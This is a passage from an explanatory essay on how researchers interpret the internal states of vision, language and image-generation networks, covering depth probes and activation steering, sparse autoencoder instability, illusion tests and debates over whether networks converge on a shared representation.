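To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Zou and Marttinen did this with models that answer questions about pictures. They rendered scenes with two objects and asked which was closer to the camera. In some scenes the closer object was higher in the picture, contrary to the usual pattern. On these scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered correctly only 42.8% of the time, although a linear probe on its activity for the two objects got the order right in 99.0% of cases.

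The experiment then strengthened what the probe had read:

1. Average the activity over the patches of each object, giving c_A and c_B.
2. Compute z = v · (c_A − c_B), where v is the direction in the activity that the probe uses. A positive z means that object A is closer.
3. Push the activity of the apparently closer object along v, and push the other object's activity the opposite way.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and record the answer.

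The procedure only amplifies what the probe found in the network and never uses the true depth. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two kinds of misleading scene.

| Change to Qwen3-VL-8B | Closer object looks smaller | Closer object is higher up |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.2 | 42.8 |
| tell the model to ignore size and height | 45.6 | 36.0 |
| push along a random direction | 51.6 | 41.5 |
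| push along the depth direction where the model prepares its answer | 51.0 | 47.6 |
| push along the depth direction at the two objects | 90.8 | 71.4 |

The depth direction can therefore control the answer, unlike a random direction. But the unmodified network mostly did not use the depth information it had, since its answers on these scenes varied only weakly with the depth reading. In Gemma-4-12B, the same method raised accuracy from 34.0% to only 37.6% when the closer object was higher up, although a probe could read the order almost perfectly at one of its layers. On real photographs, the gains were also smaller, and the Gemma models got worse.

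Deleting a state is a common alternative, but what the result shows depends on what the experimenter measures. When Sanghavi removed the depth direction from the eighth layer, the depth probe's error rose by 83%, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 1%. The probe therefore relied on the depth direction, but the experiment did not score the network's own answers, so it does not show that the network needed depth to name objects.

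*Refit the Probe* (2026) also objects that deleting one direction does not test whether the information is necessary. Suppose two units both hold the exact depth of a patch, and the probe reads only one of them. Deleting that unit ruins the probe's estimate, but a new probe could read the depth perfectly from the other unit, and so could the rest of the network.

### Splitting activity into features

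Probes find only properties that someone thought to look for. Dictionary methods try to list what is in a network's activity without deciding in advance. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, describes each pattern of activity h as a sum of a few features from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, and most of the amounts a are zero for any one input. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the images or texts that activate it.

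A sparse autoencoder is a small model with hidden causes, learned without labels, so, as with the Helmholtz machine, different sets of features may describe the same activity equally well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

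*Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports the same problem in large vision models, where small changes to the data could greatly alter the dictionaries. Its remedy requires every feature to be a weighted average of activity patterns that real images produced. *Aligned Training* (2026) disputes that this made the dictionaries more stable, and attributes the reported improvement to runs that shared their starting values.

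Some of the instability may be less serious than it looks. *Aligned Training* measures stability by pairing each feature with its closest match in the other dictionary and averaging their cosine similarities, so identical dictionaries score 1. If one run finds two features at right angles and another finds the same pair rotated by 45 degrees, the score is 0.71, even though both pairs span the same plane and can describe the same activity.

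Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that reappeared from run to run carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity. The other features mattered little individually, but together they reflected small subspaces that did reappear. A feature that survives retraining is therefore a better candidate for interpretation, though unstable features may still mean something as a group. Stability does not show that a feature stands for something in the scene, since every run might find the same brightness detector.

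### Setting a unit and looking at the image

If a network has a generative half, an experimenter can also interpret its states by setting a hidden unit, running the generative weights and looking at the resulting images. In the three-unit machine, when the hidden unit is on, both pixels are on in 53% of the images and both are off in 7%. The experimenter doesn't need labelled examples or a guess about what to look for. Hinton and colleagues could see that a unit in their network produced a particular bar, partly because they had kept the weights to the pixels positive.

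Without that constraint, looking at one unit at a time can mislead. Suppose a pixel has a bias of −3, one hidden unit adds 5 to its input, and another subtracts 5. The pixel comes on 88% of the time when only the first unit is on, 5% of the time when both units are on or both are off, and almost never when only the second is on. Someone who tested the second unit by itself would see little change and conclude that it did nothing.

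Large image generators have no short list of hidden causes, but researchers can still study them by combining probes with image generation. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested an early version of Stable Diffusion, which learned from pictures and text without depth information. Linear probes on its internal activity could mark the main object in a picture with an average overlap of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. The best score from a network with random weights was 0.30. The probes could locate the object by the second of 15 generation steps, when the picture still looked like noise to a person.

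Chen and colleagues then changed the activity during the first five steps until the probe placed the object somewhere else, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. In the finished pictures, the object's overlap with the new position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for a baseline. Changing the depth reading also changed the depth in the finished picture, with an error of 0.63, compared with a baseline of 1.02. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows that these internal states help determine the picture. Other networks measured the objects and depth in the pictures, so any mistakes they made affect the scores.

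To show that a generator represents light as a cause, one would have to find a state that, when changed, alters the shading, shadows and reflections together and leaves the shapes alone. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, ran a related test on 25 image and video generators, measuring their error when they remove noise from a picture, which generative classifiers also compare. The error usually rose when Fukiage mirrored the floor of a rendered scene so that the shadows no longer fitted the objects. But the generators responded less than people did to small mismatches in the colour of reflections, and deleting a shadow could lower the error. The generators seem to have learned much about how lit scenes look without consistently treating light as the cause.

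Some systems contain a state for light because their designers put it there. In *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, the shape model computes a light direction for each small patch and finds the most common one. Patches with a different direction flip between bump and dent. We know what the computed direction stands for because the designers wrote its formula.

A clear picture from a hidden unit shows only what the unit does in the model. In the example of the two patches, model A has a light that brightens both, and model B has a separate cause for each. Setting the light in model A to 1 brightens both patches by 1. Setting the first cause in model B to 1 brightens the first patch by 1.41 and leaves the second unchanged. Both results are easy to interpret, but if the real patches share a lamp, the cause in model B does not exist in the scene.

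### Do networks see illusions?

Illusions can test what a system assumes about the world, because they occur when its usual assumptions fail. If a network makes the same mistakes as people, it may have learned the same assumptions, but a good test has to distinguish this from other possible explanations.

First, the image may not contain the right answer. For *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes with flat artwork that looks three-dimensional. The illusions badly fooled the best depth-estimation systems. This is hardly surprising for a system with a single photograph, since a good enough painting produces the same image as the real scene. Systems with two or more views also failed, which is more informative because the differences between the views should have shown that the surface was flat.

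A model that has read about illusions may also recognise a famous figure and give the well-known answer. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew new versions of 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on them, each with and without extended thinking. Each illusion had a reversed version, in which the misleading parts favoured the opposite answer, and a control version without those parts.

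When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer, the models gave the illusion answer between 0.4% and 13% of the time. When Watanabe told them the true answer and then asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusion answer between 71% and 89% of the time, as people still report an illusion after learning the truth. Sonnet with thinking followed the misleading parts in 85% of the answers that named a side, while a fixed preference for "top" or "left" would have given 50%. In that setting, 16 of the 25 illusions had an effect that depended on the drawing.

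In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that is not there. For the control images, Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the triangle for people. The models still reported one at least 90% of the time, apparently because they recognised the figure. Watanabe adds that even the answers that did depend on the drawing may reflect what the models have learned about how people describe such pictures. Asking a model what it sees therefore cannot settle whether its visual states resemble ours.

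Evidence that does not rely on words is better. *The Art of Deception* (2024) found shifts in brightness and colour inside diffusion models that resemble the ones people see. The researchers also used the models to create new illusions that fooled human observers. Fukiage found that the 25 generators reproduced the Thatcher effect, in which flipping the eyes and mouth makes an upright face look grotesque but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. The best generator's change in error for each pair of faces correlated with people's ratings at 0.84. The best correlation for the lighting changes was 0.64.

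These results suggest that learning the statistics of images is enough to produce some human-like biases, roughly as Helmholtz would have expected. They do not show that the biases arise in the same way in brains and generators. Both could respond badly to upside-down mouths because both have been exposed to few of them, even if their internal states are very different.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Neither Claude model's answers went in the expected direction for the vertical–horizontal illusion, in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal one of the same length. The models may lack the bias, or the new drawings may have been poor versions of the illusion, since Watanabe did not test them on people.

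### Signs, or one representation of reality

If different networks developed the same internal states, that would be some evidence that the states capture the world and not just the quirks of one network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They propose that images and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either are converging on a shared statistical model of it as they get larger.

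Huh and colleagues' main evidence is that more capable language models agreed more with vision networks about which items are similar. They used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision network picked out the ten most similar pictures, and a language model picked out the ten captions most similar to the picture's own. They measured agreement as the average share of matching items in the two lists, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

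*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pictures to choose from. For one pair of networks, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, so the networks agree. In a large one, the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Two vision networks or two language models still agreed well in the large collections, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62. Vision networks and language models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

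Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement with vision no longer rose with ability in recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that it still rises if the captions are good. Across 21 language models, the correlation between ability and agreement with vision was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people and 0.46 for short, noisy ones from Wikipedia. Agreement exceeded 0.3 on two collections, but was still well below the roughly 0.5 that models of the same kind reach with each other.

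Some of the apparent convergence comes from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several common similarity scores rise as networks get wider, even if their activity is unrelated. Comparing every layer with every other and reporting the best match also favours deeper networks. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing between the two sets of activity to estimate the scores expected by chance. The convergence in overall structure then largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which inputs are neighbours.

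Shared architecture can also make networks look alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on one common similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

The best recent evidence for convergence comes from an intervention. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) assigns each word the direction in a model's activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly aligned these directions across vision and language models. When the researchers took a word's direction from a model trained only on text, rotated it and added it to part of an image inside a vision-language model, that model reported a different object there. This is stronger evidence than similar neighbours, because it shows that the matching directions have similar effects.

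Agreement up to a rotation is still weaker than agreement about causes. Models A and B differ only by a rotation, so they would score a perfect 1 on the neighbour test, although only one has a unit for the light. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the hypothesis in general, which posits the strongest kind of agreement from evidence for one of the weakest.

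Helmholtz's sign theory fits these results better because it requires only that signs be regular. Two networks could have quite different states, and any similarity between them would come from the laws their signs have to follow. Vision and language models could then agree about broad categories but differ in detail, as Koepke and colleagues found.

But the sign theory's requirement is so weak that almost any state meets it. Even an untrained network meets it, because it gives the same activity whenever it receives the same image. The unit that responds to bright-topped discs also covaries lawfully with the world, but its behaviour alone does not determine whether it is a sign of a bump or of "a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence between networks does not solve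 it.

That paper suggests studying what a state does within the whole system as it carries out a task. Suppose the network controlled a robot hand, and the unit made the hand close around the disc as if it stuck out. When the disc was a dent, the hand would close on nothing. That would be a reason to call the unit a mistaken sign of a bump rather than a correct sign of "a bump or a dent".
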